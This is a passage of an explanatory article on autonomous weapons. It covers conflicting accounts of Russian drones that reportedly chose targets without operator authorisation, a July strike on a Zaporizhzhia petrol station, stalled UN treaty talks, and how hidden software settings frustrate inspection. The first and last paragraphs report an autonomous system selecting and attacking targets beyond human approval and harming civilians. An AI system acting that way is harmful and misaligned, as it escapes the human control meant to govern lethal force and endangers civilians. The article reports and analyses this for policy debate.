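Accounts of Russian practice conflict. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press in an early 2026 article that operators still had to choose the target and that the drones lacked automatic decision-making. Her institute had earlier described a Russian drone that reportedly chose targets without an operator's authorisation, and the Zaporizhzhia strike followed in July. She may have been describing the great majority of Russian drones, and the exceptions are still few.

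A growing number of states and campaign groups want to regulate or ban autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to agree on a treaty by 2026. In August 2026 states were still negotiating and had not agreed on any binding rules specific to these weapons, UNITED24 Media reported. The main talks proceed by consensus, so any participating state can hold them up.

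Even a signed treaty would be hard to enforce. Target lists, search areas and time limits are software settings that an army can change the night before an attack. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside of a drone whether it needs human approval to attack. Ukraine learned what targets the Molniya drones were set to find only because Russia had left their computers unencrypted. A treaty could require armies to keep records of these settings for later investigations, but the army under suspicion would hold the records.

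Russia is right that existing law covers some of the worst cases. If the Zaporizhzhia petrol station served only civilians, attacking it was unlawful whether a pilot or a program targeted the propane tanks. New rules would matter more where an army chooses a lawful kind of target but uses software that cannot reliably recognise it.
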